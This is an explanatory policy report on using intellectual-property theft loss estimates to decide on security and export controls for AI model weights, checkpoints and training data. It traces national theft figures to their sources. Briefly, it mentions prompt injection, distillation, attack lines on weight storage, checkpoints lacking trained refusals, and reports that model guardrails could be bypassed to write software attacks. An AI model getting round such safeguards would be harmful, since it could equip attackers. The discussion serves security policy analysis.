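# Measuring Losses from Trade-Secret and Intellectual-Property Theft to Decide on Security Controls for AI Model Weights, Checkpoints and Training Data

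## AI assets, trade secrets and the ways they leave a company

Trade-secret theft is the taking, use or disclosure of valuable confidential information by improper means. Companies, economists and governments have published estimates of its cost that range from millions of dollars a year to trillions. Governments are beginning to restrict the transfer of three things that AI companies own: the weights of their models, the checkpoints they save during training, and the data the models learn from. Supporters of these restrictions often cite the cost of intellectual-property theft. Whether a loss estimate supports a restriction depends on what a company loses when one of these assets leaves and on how it left, since much of what leaves an AI company does so lawfully.

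### Weights, checkpoints and training data

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* describes a model as two files: a simple program that sets out its structure, and a much larger file of weights, the learned numbers that express the connections inside the network. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) gives a layman's picture of the weights file, which might read "layer 3, matrix 5: 0.1, 1.2" and so on for billions of entries. A training program, not a person, adjusts these numbers over weeks or months until the model does better on its training data. Anyone who has the finished file and enough computing power can run the model. Lacking the original program is little obstacle, because other software can usually read the same weights.

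The weights of an expensive model can fit on a portable drive. One trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes. RAND, a research organisation, notes that weights are the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing, and that a thief can use them directly. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of the chips that run them, says that using a stolen copy costs almost nothing extra. The thief can run the model, fine-tune it (train it a little further) or sell access to it. The paper also says that the owner then loses its competitive advantage entirely, which seems too strong, because the thief still needs chips and customers and the owner keeps improving its own model.

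A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during or after training. Companies save many of them in one run, so that a crash does not destroy all the work. Customers use a late one, saved after the final tuning. An early checkpoint gives worse answers, but someone with the means can continue training from it, and it may lack the refusals that a company trains into a model near the end. A checkpoint for resuming a run usually also holds the training program's running records, which can make it several times as large as the weights alone.

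Training data are the text, examples, tasks and graded answers from which a model learns. They can take up far more storage than the weights. Ten trillion words of English, at about six bytes a word, take up 60 terabytes, though a set of tasks that experts wrote and graded may be tiny by comparison. Whatever the dataset's size, its holder cannot ask it questions and must pay for a training run before getting anything out of it. Much of the bulk also comes from outside the company. Henderson and Lemley note that many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filter it. Someone who steals such a dataset gains mainly the filtering, whereas someone who steals expert-written tasks gains material that a rival could not download anywhere.

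Model weights, checkpoints and training data are files, and copying a file leaves the original in place. A company whose weights are copied can keep serving the same model to the same customers, and may not know about the theft. The theft alone therefore does not cause a loss equal to what the asset cost to make. The owner loses money if the thief wins its customers, forces down its prices, or would otherwise have paid for a licence. If a foreign government laboratory takes the file and never sells anything, the owner's accounts may show no loss, even though the laboratory has gained a great deal.

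### What makes a file a trade secret

A trade secret is information that is not generally known, that has value because it is secret, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The United States Code, in *§1839. Definitions* (2021), includes almost any financial, scientific or technical information, in whatever form the owner stores it. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, sets much the same three conditions, according to Searle (2021) in *The economic and innovation impacts of trade secrets*. Information that stops meeting any one of them is no longer a trade secret, as *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft*, a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, points out. No office registers or examines trade secrets in advance, so a company that sues over a theft may first have to prove that the stolen information was a trade secret.

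Until 2016, the American test for a trade secret was whether "the public" knew the information or could readily find it out. Congress then replaced "the public" with any other person who could profit from the information. Under the new wording, a training technique that every leading laboratory already uses is hardly a secret, even if nobody outside the industry has heard of it.

Weights and checkpoints that a company keeps on guarded servers meet the conditions for a trade secret without much difficulty. Selling access to a model does not end the secrecy, because customers see its answers but not its weights. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) counts both weight values and the datasets selected for training among the things a developer can protect as trade secrets. Training data is a more mixed case. A public web page does not become secret because a company has downloaded it, but the American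 definition includes compilations, so a company's selection of public pages may be a secret. Knowledge that is not stored in a particular file can also qualify. Wright, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, includes tuning methods and the knowledge of which approaches failed, which can spare a rival many expensive experiments.

Information qualifies as a trade secret only if the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Dreyfus' *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026), from a French intellectual-property firm, recommends technical access controls, confidentiality terms in contracts and suitable internal organisation. A developer that let any contractor copy its weights might find after a theft that they did not qualify as a trade secret.

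An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Publishing the weights permanently ends their secrecy, so nobody can misappropriate them as a trade secret afterward. The owner also cannot easily withdraw them. Henderson and Lemley recount how Meta sent takedown requests to unofficial sites hosting its Llama model, then gave up as copies spread and recipients began to contest the requests. A company that publishes its weights can still keep the training data and the methods behind them secret.

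Other kinds of intellectual property fill the gap poorly. A patent gives its holder an exclusive right in exchange for disclosure, so patenting a training method reveals it to every rival. Dreyfus adds that a trained model is not patentable without some further technical effect.

Copyright may not protect model weights, because it requires human authorship and no human chooses the individual weights. It also excludes purely functional material, which weights arguably are. The best counterargument is that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, which people cannot read either. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code derives from a program somebody wrote, whereas weights have no such original. That seems right to the extent that authorship is what counts, but *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether choosing the data,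 algorithms and settings makes the trainer an author. For datasets, American copyright in a compilation requires some creativity in the selection. Taking everything on the internet hardly counts as selecting, so a narrow dataset for specialist fine-tuning has a better chance of protection.

European law adds a separate right in databases that took substantial investment to assemble. Wolters Kluwer's contributor thinks that weights could fall under it, while Dreyfus holds that they do not. Weights may not qualify because the right rewards collecting existing material, and training looks more like creating new material. Only makers based in the European Union can claim the right, which excludes American laboratories. Most of the legal protection for weights therefore comes from trade-secret law. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* said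 that AI companies now sue over trade secrets partly because other protection is scarce and partly because competition for engineers is fierce.

### Five ways out, and which of them are theft

Misappropriation is the legal term for trade-secret theft. Under the United States Code, a person misappropriates a secret by acquiring it while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means. Using or disclosing it without consent can also count, for example when the person had a duty to keep it confidential. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy. They do not include reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by examining it) or independent derivation, so business lost to a rival that reached the same result through its own research is not a loss from theft.

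**An insider takes the asset.** An employee copies files to which he or she has legitimate access. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and, by the prosecutors' account, began copying confidential documents three years later, while a young Chinese company was trying to recruit him. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, according to Reuters's *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft counts stood. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The documents concerned the hardware and software Google uses to train large models,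 not a model's weights. Classifying the case as a proven theft for a foreign state would go further than the judge did.

**An intruder copies it.** Someone with no right of access breaks in over a network, through a supplier or in person, which is theft by any definition. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's report on the subject, reports 38 distinct lines of attack. The possible attackers range from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. *CloakLM* attributes much of the exposure to the everyday running of models, because companies serve them from rented chips and shared data centres in many places, where the same weights stay unchanged through millions of requests.

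**Employees who change jobs take knowledge with them.** This is lawful unless they take or disclose a trade secret, which is hard for outsiders to judge. In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that departing engineers had taken source code and other confidential information. Judge Rita Lin dismissed a first version of the suit in February 2026 and dismissed the case for good in June, finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced an engineer to misappropriate anything, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* summarised her reasoning as being that asking a new hire about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. Her ruling was about what xAI could show against OpenAI, and it does not establish that no employee took files.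 Still, companies have an incentive to call any painful departure a theft. *U.S. International Trade Commission's Trade Secrets Roundtable* (Kim, Linton and Semanik, 2016) records one participant's warning that firms may press claims against people who are only using their own skills. Counting the engineers who leave for competitors is therefore a poor way to measure trade-secret theft.

**A customer distils the outputs.** Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. The customer needs only an account, not access to the weights. Developers commonly forbid distillation in their terms of use, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that those terms hold up well against competitors. The terms bind at most the customer who accepted them, not a third party that finds the answers posted online, and the developer probably does not own the answers. The general rule on reverse engineering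 also works against the developer. *Reverse Engineering* (2017), part of an American Bar Association handbook, describes it as uniformly accepted, even for products that contain trade secrets.

Some distillation may turn out to be misappropriation. Mondaq's *Developing an IP Strategy for Protecting AI Assets and Outputs* suggests that "improper means" may extend to scraping (the automated collection of material from a site) and to prompt injection, in which a user manipulates a model with crafted inputs. A customer who opens accounts under false names also comes close to misrepresentation, which the statute lists as an improper means. But the law is unsettled, and counting all distillation as theft in a loss estimate presumes how that legal question will be answered.

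**The owner sells or publishes the asset lawfully.** A company may license its weights to a foreign customer or publish them. This is not theft, even if a rival state obtains the same weights that a thief would have given it. Regulators sometimes treat published models more lightly than closed ones. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from certain documentation duties, and cites reports that the White House's voluntary review of advanced models excludes open-weight models.

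### Rules on transfer and rules on storage

An export control is a rule that forbids sending an item or giving access to it, either abroad or to a foreign person, or that requires a licence to do so. For example, under an export control on model weights, an American company would need a licence before copying its newest model's weights to an overseas data centre to run the model there.

A deemed export is the release of a controlled item to a foreign person inside the United States. If a company lets an engineer in its California office open a controlled file, and the engineer is a foreign citizen without U.S. permanent residence, the law counts the release as an export to the engineer's country, even though no file crosses a border.

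A security requirement is a rule about how an owner must store and guard an asset, whether or not anyone exports it. For example, a government might require that weights stay encrypted on an isolated network and that two employees approve every copy. The RAND report defines five security levels for weights, which could serve as a scale for such a rule.

These rules act on different routes. An export control most directly affects lawful sales, because a thief will not apply for a licence. It may also hinder an insider somewhat, if the deemed-export rule keeps that person from getting access to the file. A security requirement makes copying harder for insiders and intruders but does not affect lawful sales. Neither kind of rule, if it covers only the weights file, prevents a customer from distilling the model's answers through an ordinary account, or an engineer from resigning and using what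 they remember. If a loss figure consists largely of losses from departures and distillation, it therefore gives little support to a rule about where the weights may be stored or sent, however large the figure is.

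## Decide what a loss figure has to show

A loss figure that supports one control may be useless for another, so an analyst has to identify the control before deciding what the figure must show. Since January 2025, American and Chinese authorities have adopted or proposed five measures that relate to AI weights, checkpoints or training data, though some have little to do with theft.

### Five measures and the reasons given for them

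The most detailed of the five, the AI Diffusion Rule, is no longer in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued it in January 2025 as a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips and model weights. The rule created a control category, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of the most advanced models. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the threshold as more than 10^26 computing operations in training. The Bureau treated training compute as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance.

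That threshold could rise. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) exempted a closed model if it was trained with fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the best open-weight one. If matching the best open-weight model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no licence, even though it exceeded the original limit.

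Sending weights above the threshold to any country required a licence. The Bureau would normally refuse one if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies from these 19 places did not have to apply if they kept the weights in a facility that met set security conditions. The facility could be anywhere except Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China.

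The preamble to the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), opens by listing the dangers of advanced models, which could serve foreign armies and intelligence services, help amateurs build weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. The list does not include commercial losses from stolen intellectual property. However, the rule's security conditions for approved data centres required operators to analyse the consequences of an attack, "expressed as a measure of loss, such as cost in dollars", when they planned their defences. So the Bureau wanted a loss figure for deciding how to protect a data centre, which is a different decision from whether weights may go abroad.

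Companies never had to comply with the rule, because the Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025, two days before compliance would have begun, that it would not enforce it. A year later the GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026, through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rescission also removed Category 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

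Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts how the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter on June 12, 2026 that it needed a licence before releasing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter went only to Anthropic and named the models. Reportedly, another company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safety guardrails and use them to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. The concern was what a customer could do with the running model, which required no theft. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. A second letter, on June 26, let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. The models returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many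 Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

The June letter also treated remote access to a model as a controlled release. The Bureau had long held that a foreign customer's remote use of software on an American server is not an export if the customer cannot download the software, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A customer of Anthropic has sued to overturn the letter. If the letter's reading survives, an export licence could cover the ordinary accounts through which customers distil a model, which a control on the weights file cannot do.

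NSTM-4, a memorandum from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, is one of two American measures of April 2026 that deal directly with distillation. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes its finding that entities based mainly in China are running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The memorandum commits the administration to sharing information with AI companies, developing defences with them and exploring ways to hold the foreign actors accountable, but it does not itself impose a penalty.

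The other is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283. It would give the executive branch 180 days to identify entities that have conducted extraction attacks. Officials would publish a list of them and decide whether to restrict exports to them, and the president could freeze their property. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on April 22, 2026. It then still needed to pass the full House and the Senate and be signed by the president, possibly as part of the annual defence bill. Although its title refers to theft, the bill targets distillation, whose legal status is unsettled. It would also require officials to assess the economic and security consequences of the attacks, so Congress would be commissioning a loss estimate to guide later sanctions rather than acting on an existing one.

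China's draft catalogue, in Announcement No. 48 of October 2026, expressly covers key checkpoints as well as weights. A model would fall under it if its training took 10^26 operations, if it had 2 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), or if it ranked in the top ten. The draft also covers models trained on "core data", Chinese data-security law's term for data bearing on national security, the vital parts of the economy and major public interests. None of these criteria depends on what the owner would lose if someone stole the model.

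The reasons officials gave for the American measures therefore do not depend on a dollar total for stolen intellectual property, and neither do the Chinese criteria. Such a total could still be relevant, but an analyst who uses one is adding a new argument and has to explain where it fits.

### What the export-control statute asks

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main law behind American export controls on commercial technology. Section 4817 of Title 50 of the United States Code, which comes from that Act, sets out how the government should identify "emerging and foundational" technologies for control. The technology must be essential to national security. Officials must also take into account three factors:

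- how far foreign countries have developed the technology;
- what a control would do to its development in the United States;
- how effective the control would be at limiting its spread to foreign countries.

Mayer Brown notes that the June letter to Anthropic invoked this section. The Diffusion Rule placed model weights under regional stability instead, so the factors may not have applied to it. They are still sensible questions to ask about any export control on AI, but knowing the total losses from theft doesn't answer any of them.

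Development abroad matters because refusing to export something achieves little if the buyer can get its equivalent elsewhere. A large theft total could support the case for a control or weaken it. Heavy theft of AI secrets might mean that foreign laboratories cannot build comparable models themselves, which would favour a control, or that they have already taken what they needed, in which case the control comes too late. An analyst would have to compare the best foreign models with the American ones to tell which is true. The Diffusion Rule's rising threshold made part of this comparison automatically by releasing closed models from control once equally capable weights were public.

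A control can harm domestic development, because American laboratories may lose foreign customers or the help of foreign engineers who can no longer open the files. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* recounts that seven Republican senators raised a version of this objection in April 2025, telling the Commerce Secretary that the rule would burden American companies and drive other countries to cheap Chinese substitutes. Theft probably harms domestic development too, because companies invest less in research that others will steal. But a control reduces that harm only to the extent that it prevents theft, and a total loss figure doesn't show how much theft it would prevent.

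A loss figure also doesn't show how effective a control would be. If thefts cost $10 billion a year, that figure is the same whether a control would stop nine-tenths of them or none.

A large commercial loss also does not show that a technology is essential to national security. The theft of a model for making films could cost its owner far more than the theft of a model for designing pathogens.

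The best case for citing theft totals under the Act rests on its statement of policy, which the Bureau of Industry and Security quoted in the Diffusion Rule's preamble. In that statement, Congress declared that national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science and technology. A long record of theft that eroded this leadership would be relevant background. It could persuade an official that there is something worth protecting, but it would not help the official choose between requiring a licence, requiring a guarded building and making no new rule.

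An official who ignored the three factors may not face consequences, because the Act exempts most decisions under it from the usual procedures for challenging an agency in court. In practice, the factors may do more to make the analysis rigorous than to limit what the government does.

### Whose loss the figure counts

"Loss" can refer to four different quantities, and one of them can be large while another is zero.

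The owner's loss is the profit or asset value that the owner loses because of the theft. In an invented example, a foreign rival steals a laboratory's weights and sells a cheap copy of its service. The laboratory earns $100 million less profit as a result, so the owner's loss is $100 million.

The nation's loss takes in everyone else in the country as well. If American customers save $40 million by using the cheap copy, the United States has lost $60 million, not $100 million. If the thief had been another American company, much of the profit would simply have moved from one American firm to another. The nation's loss can also be larger than the owner's, because laboratories that expect to be robbed may do less research, and other companies would have built on that research. Roughly:

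nation's loss = owner's loss − gains to other residents + benefits to other residents from research that no longer happens

Adding up the losses that companies report gives only the first term on the right, the owners' losses, even if the total is presented as a national loss.

The taker's gain is what the party that obtains the asset saves or becomes able to do. A foreign military laboratory that copies a model might avoid spending $500 million on training its own, even if the owner loses nothing. The gain can be much smaller than what the owner spent on the model, for example if the taker lacks the chips to run it at scale.

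Harm to security is the damage done when the taker, or someone it supplies, uses the new capability. All the dangers in the Diffusion Rule's preamble are of this kind. This harm need not appear in any company's accounts, and its size has no fixed relation to the price of the model.

Each of these quantities bears on different controls. An owner's loss mainly justifies spending by the owner. A company that expects theft to cost it $100 million already has a reason to pay for better security, as long as each extra dollar reduces the expected loss by more than a dollar. To justify a security mandate, a government needs further evidence, such as evidence that companies underestimate their own risk or that part of the damage falls on people outside the company. The useful figure for a mandate on guarding weights is therefore the part of the nation's loss and the security harm that the owner does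 not already bear.

For an export control, the taker's gain and the harm to security it makes possible matter most. Governments refuse a licence to deny someone a capability, so a large loss to the owner does not justify a refusal that would fail to do that. Sanctions against distillers also depend on the taker's gain, because they are meant to make a campaign cost more than it yields. Just Security concedes that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular Chinese laboratory, so the yield is uncertain.

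### A thief does not apply for a licence

Theft losses support security requirements more directly than they support export licensing. More secure storage reduces theft, whereas a licence requirement mostly affects transfers that theft figures leave out. Intruders and employees who steal do not apply for licences, and since they are already breaking the law, not having one adds at most another offence.

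An additional offence of unlicensed export may help prosecutors. For that charge, they would not have to prove intent to benefit a foreign government, the point on which the espionage counts against Ding failed, but they would have to show that a controlled file went abroad or to a foreign person. The charge seems unlikely to deter people who are already willing to risk prison for trade-secret theft.

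The Diffusion Rule's licence requirement for weights did very little about insiders, one of the main routes for theft. It did not apply to deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies with headquarters in the 19 listed places, so a foreign engineer permanently employed at an American laboratory could open the weights just as before. The exemption was probably sensible, since American laboratories employ many foreign engineers.

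Defenders of licensing reasonably reply that a government can attach conditions to its permission, as the Diffusion Rule did in some detail. A company using the exception for weights had to store them on dedicated devices that no other organisation used. It also needed a plan for vetting everyone with access and a programme for detecting insider threats. Accredited outside assessors had to certify the facility's basic security every year.

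The company also had to limit how fast data could leave through each interface that gave access to the weights. If the permitted rate let someone extract the whole file within six months, the interface had to be narrow, well defined and reviewed by the company for extraction attacks. For a model of one trillion weights, which takes up two terabytes, that rate is about 127 kilobytes a second, much slower than an ordinary home internet connection. These conditions directly address intruders and insiders, so a theft estimate is relevant to them.

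Refusing licences can also reduce the number of places where the weights could be stolen. If a company keeps copies at 20 sites, each with an independent 1% chance of theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 18%. If refusals cut the number of sites to 12, the chance falls to about 11%. The real reduction could be smaller, because thieves choose their targets and may turn to the weakest remaining site. It could be larger if the refused sites were in countries whose governments might seize the equipment.

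Licensing most clearly affects theft when a foreign recipient gets the weights lawfully and then passes them on without permission, because refusing the license would have prevented both transfers. The Bureau had this risk in mind when it warned cloud providers about training advanced models for customers from outside the listed countries, since such a customer could easily send the finished weights to a forbidden destination.

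I think this reply succeeds for some theft losses, but only for some.

The storage conditions are in effect security requirements, and a government with the legal authority could impose them without an export licence. They also did not apply to a laboratory that kept every copy of its weights in the United States, because it needed no export licence to do so. Yet the laboratory's own offices are probably where the most people can access the files. A theft figure therefore supports licensing only for losses from copies held abroad or passed on by foreign recipients. Anyone who cites a total in favour of a licence has to estimate that portion first.

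### Training data that American companies sell

Valuable training data, by contrast, can reach a foreign rival without being stolen. American companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor build specialised training data for AI laboratories. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) reports that American firms sell such data to Chinese laboratories, which train their models on it. Dagher criticises policymakers for concentrating on chips and ignoring the data providers, and argues that policymakers could stop the sales under existing law.

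The owner agrees to these sales, so nobody misappropriates anything, and the owner receives payment, so the loss is negative. Even a perfect count of trade-secret theft would not include them.

Yet a licence requirement fits this case much better than stolen weights. The seller is a known American company with a contract and an invoice. It would have to apply for the licence, and a refusal would normally stop the sale. Stricter storage rules would not prevent the sale, because the owner hands the data over on purpose.

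An analyst would need to know how much worse, or how much later, the Chinese models would be without the purchased data. The purchase price is useful evidence, which is not available in a theft, because a laboratory that pays $10 million for a dataset presumably expects to gain at least that much from it. But a ban might take away less than that gain, because the laboratory might get similar data elsewhere. If a Chinese or European supplier could produce a similar dataset for $11 million, the laboratory would lose only about $1 million and some time. This is the same question that the statute raises about development abroad.

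The sellers' revenue counts against the control, since a ban would take it away and might leave them with less to spend on new datasets for American laboratories. But a sale can still harm the country as a whole. If the seller earns $10 million in profit and the improved Chinese model then takes $30 million in profit from American developers, the United States is $20 million worse off, before counting any savings to American customers or any harm to security. The economic case for requiring a licence is that the seller has no reason to consider the developers' loss, and that the sale may also harm security.

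## Trace the national totals to their sources

After identifying which loss matters for a control, an analyst needs to check whether the available figure measures it. That figure is usually a national total, such as the claim that intellectual-property theft costs the United States hundreds of billions of dollars a year. To check it, the analyst follows the citations back one source at a time, noting what was counted, whose loss it was, and which year and country the figure covers. Sometimes this leads to collected data, but often it leads to an assumption or to no identifiable source.

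### The $250 billion figure

In the 2000s, the figure usually cited in Washington for the American economy's losses to intellectual-property theft was $200 billion to $250 billion a year. A 2008 congressional report, quoted in Mark Cohen's *The 600 Billion Dollar China IP Echo Chamber* (China IPR), called this a conservative estimate and added that the theft had eliminated 750,000 jobs. Cohen had also used the figure when he was the American intellectual-property attaché in Beijing from 2004 to 2008. He cited it when asking for a higher diplomatic rank, because it seemed odd to assign a problem of that size to an official with no staff.

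The figure appeared to have official backing. The FBI had put it in a press release in 2002, and the customs agency had announced losses of $200 billion and 750,000 jobs the same year. In 2010 GAO asked both agencies where their numbers came from. The FBI had no record of any data or method behind its figure. A customs official said the agency's figures were of uncertain origin and that it no longer used them. The agency had sent its staff a memo in March 2009 telling them to stop using the figures, but another part of the Department of Homeland Security kept using them.

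Julian Sanchez had already traced both figures further back as a journalist, and he describes what he found in the Cato Institute's *How Copyright Industries Con Congress*. The dollar figure came from a 1991 sidebar in *Forbes* (Cohen thinks it may have been a 1993 article), which named no source and used the figure for something different, the size of the whole world market in counterfeit goods. The jobs figure came from a 1986 speech in which the commerce secretary said the country could lose between 130,000 and 750,000 jobs to counterfeiting. Nobody at the Commerce Department could explain that range, and later users cited only the top of it.

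So the dollar figure stayed the same while its meaning changed twice, from world sales of fakes to American companies' losses to counterfeiting, and then to the American economy's losses to intellectual-property theft in general. Both changes matter because a dollar spent on a fake rarely costs the brand's owner a dollar of profit, and many of the brands that counterfeiters copy belong to companies outside the United States.

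Cohen suggests another origin, an OECD estimate that counterfeits made up 1.95% of world trade in 2007, or about $250 billion. But the OECD published that estimate in 2009, seven years after the FBI's press release. An older rule of thumb, that fakes are 5% to 7% of world trade, fits the dates better but is even less well supported. People usually attribute it to the International Chamber of Commerce. In ABC News' *Digital Technology Spurs World of Fakes*, a Chamber official introduced it with the words "we reckon". GAO found no evidence for the rule. New York City's comptroller had nevertheless used it to estimate $456 billion, which is 6% of the $7.6 trillion of world trade in 2003.

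Citation trails like this are common. Salmon, in *All counterfeiting statistics are bullshit*, looked up a car industry survey that an anti-counterfeiting group had cited and found only a citation of a government report. Salmon also estimated total counterfeit trade from customs seizures. He halved the value that customs reported, assumed that officers catch 8% of counterfeit imports, and got $4.8 billion, compared with an OECD estimate of $200 billion. The 8% is a guess, as any other rate would be.

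In the 2008 law whose accompanying report quoted the $250 billion figure, Congress also told GAO to measure the damage. GAO replied that this was not feasible. Any estimate needs a substitution rate, the share of fakes whose buyers would otherwise have bought the real thing, and that rate varies by product. It also needs a price for the fakes. In 2009 customs seized a shipment of sunglasses worth $12,146 at their domestic value and $7.9 million at the manufacturer's suggested retail price, 650 times as much. Most of the experts and studies GAO consulted suggested that the problem was sizeable, but GAO did not put a number on it.

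### The three parts of $225 billion to $600 billion

The range that officials have quoted most since 2017 is $225 billion to $600 billion a year, and its trail is much easier to follow. It comes from the IP Commission's *The Theft of American Intellectual Property* (2017), an update by a private bipartisan group under Admiral Dennis Blair and the former ambassador Jon Huntsman. In 2013 the group had spoken only of hundreds of billions and had called the exact value unknowable. In 2017 it added up three parts:

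- counterfeit and pirated physical goods, $29 billion to $41 billion;
- pirated software, $18 billion;
- theft of trade secrets, $180 billion to $540 billion.

For the first part, the Commission applied OECD percentages to American trade. It estimated that between $58 billion and $118 billion of counterfeit goods entered the United States in 2015, and that counterfeiters sold $85 billion of fake American goods worldwide. It assumed that 20% of these sales displaced genuine ones. The Commission admits that nobody can know the true share, and at 10% this part would be half as large. The Commission also counted some goods twice, because the $85 billion includes fake American products sold in the United States, which the import estimate already covers.

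Even when a sale is displaced, the country loses less than the sale price. In *How costly is Chinese IP theft*, published on The Money Illusion, the economist Scott Sumner imagines his wife buying a counterfeit handbag for $100 instead of an American one and enjoying it. He asks how that could cost America $100. The American maker loses only the profit on one handbag, and the buyer still has a handbag.

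The IP Commission calculated the software part as 0.1% of American GDP. It based that percentage on an estimate by the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, that the world's pirated software was worth $64.3 billion in 2011, about 0.1% of world GDP. The result is roughly the value of the pirated software that Americans would use if they pirated at the world's average rate. It does not measure what American software companies lose, since much of the piracy of their products happens abroad. It also looks high as an estimate of piracy inside the United States, because the Alliance's own figure for 2017, which Cohen cites, was $8.6 billion.

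An analyst considering a rule on model weights can set both of these parts aside. Of the counterfeits that customs officers seized, 95% infringed trademarks, and no storage rule for AI companies would affect counterfeit handbags or unlicensed office software. Excluding both parts removes $47 billion from the low total and $59 billion from the high one. The rest is trade-secret theft, about 79% of the low total and 90% of the high one.

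The totals also do not measure theft by China, though people often quote them as if they did. The IP Commission reports that 87% of the counterfeits seized at the American border came from China and Hong Kong. Cohen objects to using that share for all intellectual-property theft, because customs seizures do not show who steals trade secrets.

### A research budget reported as a loss

To support its range, the IP Commission cited William Evanina, the national counterintelligence executive, who estimated in November 2015 that economic espionage through hacking cost the country $400 billion a year. The Commission said it had found no evidence that cast doubt on this estimate, but Evanina's own office had published such evidence four years earlier. The Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive (2011) had sponsored a survey of the academic literature on economic espionage. It reported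 that estimates of annual losses ran from $2 billion to $400 billion or more, and concluded that they "range so widely as to be meaningless".

In a text box in the same 2011 document, the office suggested American spending on research and development as a possible proxy for the unmeasured loss. That spending was $398 billion in 2008, or 2.8% of GDP. The office reasoned that research spending shows what new ideas cost to develop, and so indicates the value of the information most exposed to theft. It did not say that thieves took all of that value. A loss of $398 billion would have required thieves to make a whole year's research by every company, university and government agency worthless to those who had paid for it.

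Some news reports still mistook the research budget for the loss. DWW's *US agency identifies China and Russia as primary cyberespionage threats* reported that the office put annual losses as high as $398 billion. Fox News' *U.S. Calls Out China and Russia for Cyber Espionage Costing Billions* (2015) reported that lost research could be costing up to $398 billion. Intelligence officials' estimate at the time was much lower, about $50 billion for 2009, according to ABC News' *US Official Singles Out China, Russia on Cyber-Spying* (2011). When Robert Bryant, then head of the office, mentioned $400 billion at the press conference, he was describing the research budget and what would happen if someone stole the research it paid for.

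Evanina's $400 billion may have come from a separate calculation, and its match with the 2011 numbers may be a coincidence. But the Commission does not explain how he reached it, so the figure cannot count as independent confirmation.

In *The Scope of the Problem*, Segal draws the practical consequence of the 2011 finding, which is that costly security is hard to justify when nobody knows the losses. He adds that the surveys behind the published numbers are often conducted by security firms, which benefit when hacking looks serious. He also asks whether espionage takes more technology than American companies transfer lawfully through joint ventures, which cannot be determined from any theft total.

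### How trade-secret theft became 1% to 3% of GDP

The Commission's figures of $180 billion and $540 billion are 1% and 3% of an $18 trillion economy. The percentages come from a February 2014 report by the accounting firm PwC and CREATe.org, a non-profit that advises companies on protecting their intellectual property. CREATe.org's president attached the report to her Senate testimony that May, *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft* (Passman, 2014). The two organisations mainly wanted to give companies a way to value and protect their own secrets, and the national estimate fills only three pages of the report.

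They ruled out direct measurement, since many companies do not know that someone has stolen their secrets and others do not disclose it. Instead, they used spending on research and development as what they called a core proxy for the value of trade secrets. The United States spent $414 billion on R&D in 2011, or 2.7% of GDP. They argued that the real value had to be much greater, because researchers had found that a dollar of R&D produces $2.90 of other economic activity in the same year and $16 to $69 over the next ten years.

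They then chose seven illicit activities that are also under-reported and hard to measure, and plotted these and R&D as shares of GDP. Most of the eight lay between 1% and 3%, so they used that range as their estimate for trade-secret theft.

| Proxy | Amount | Share of GDP | Whose GDP | Between 1% and 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | $1 trillion | 2.9% | World | Yes |
| Research and development | $414 billion | 2.7% | United States | Yes |
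| Black markets | $1.8 trillion | 2.5% | World | Yes |
| Narcotics | $193 billion | 1.4% | United States | Yes |
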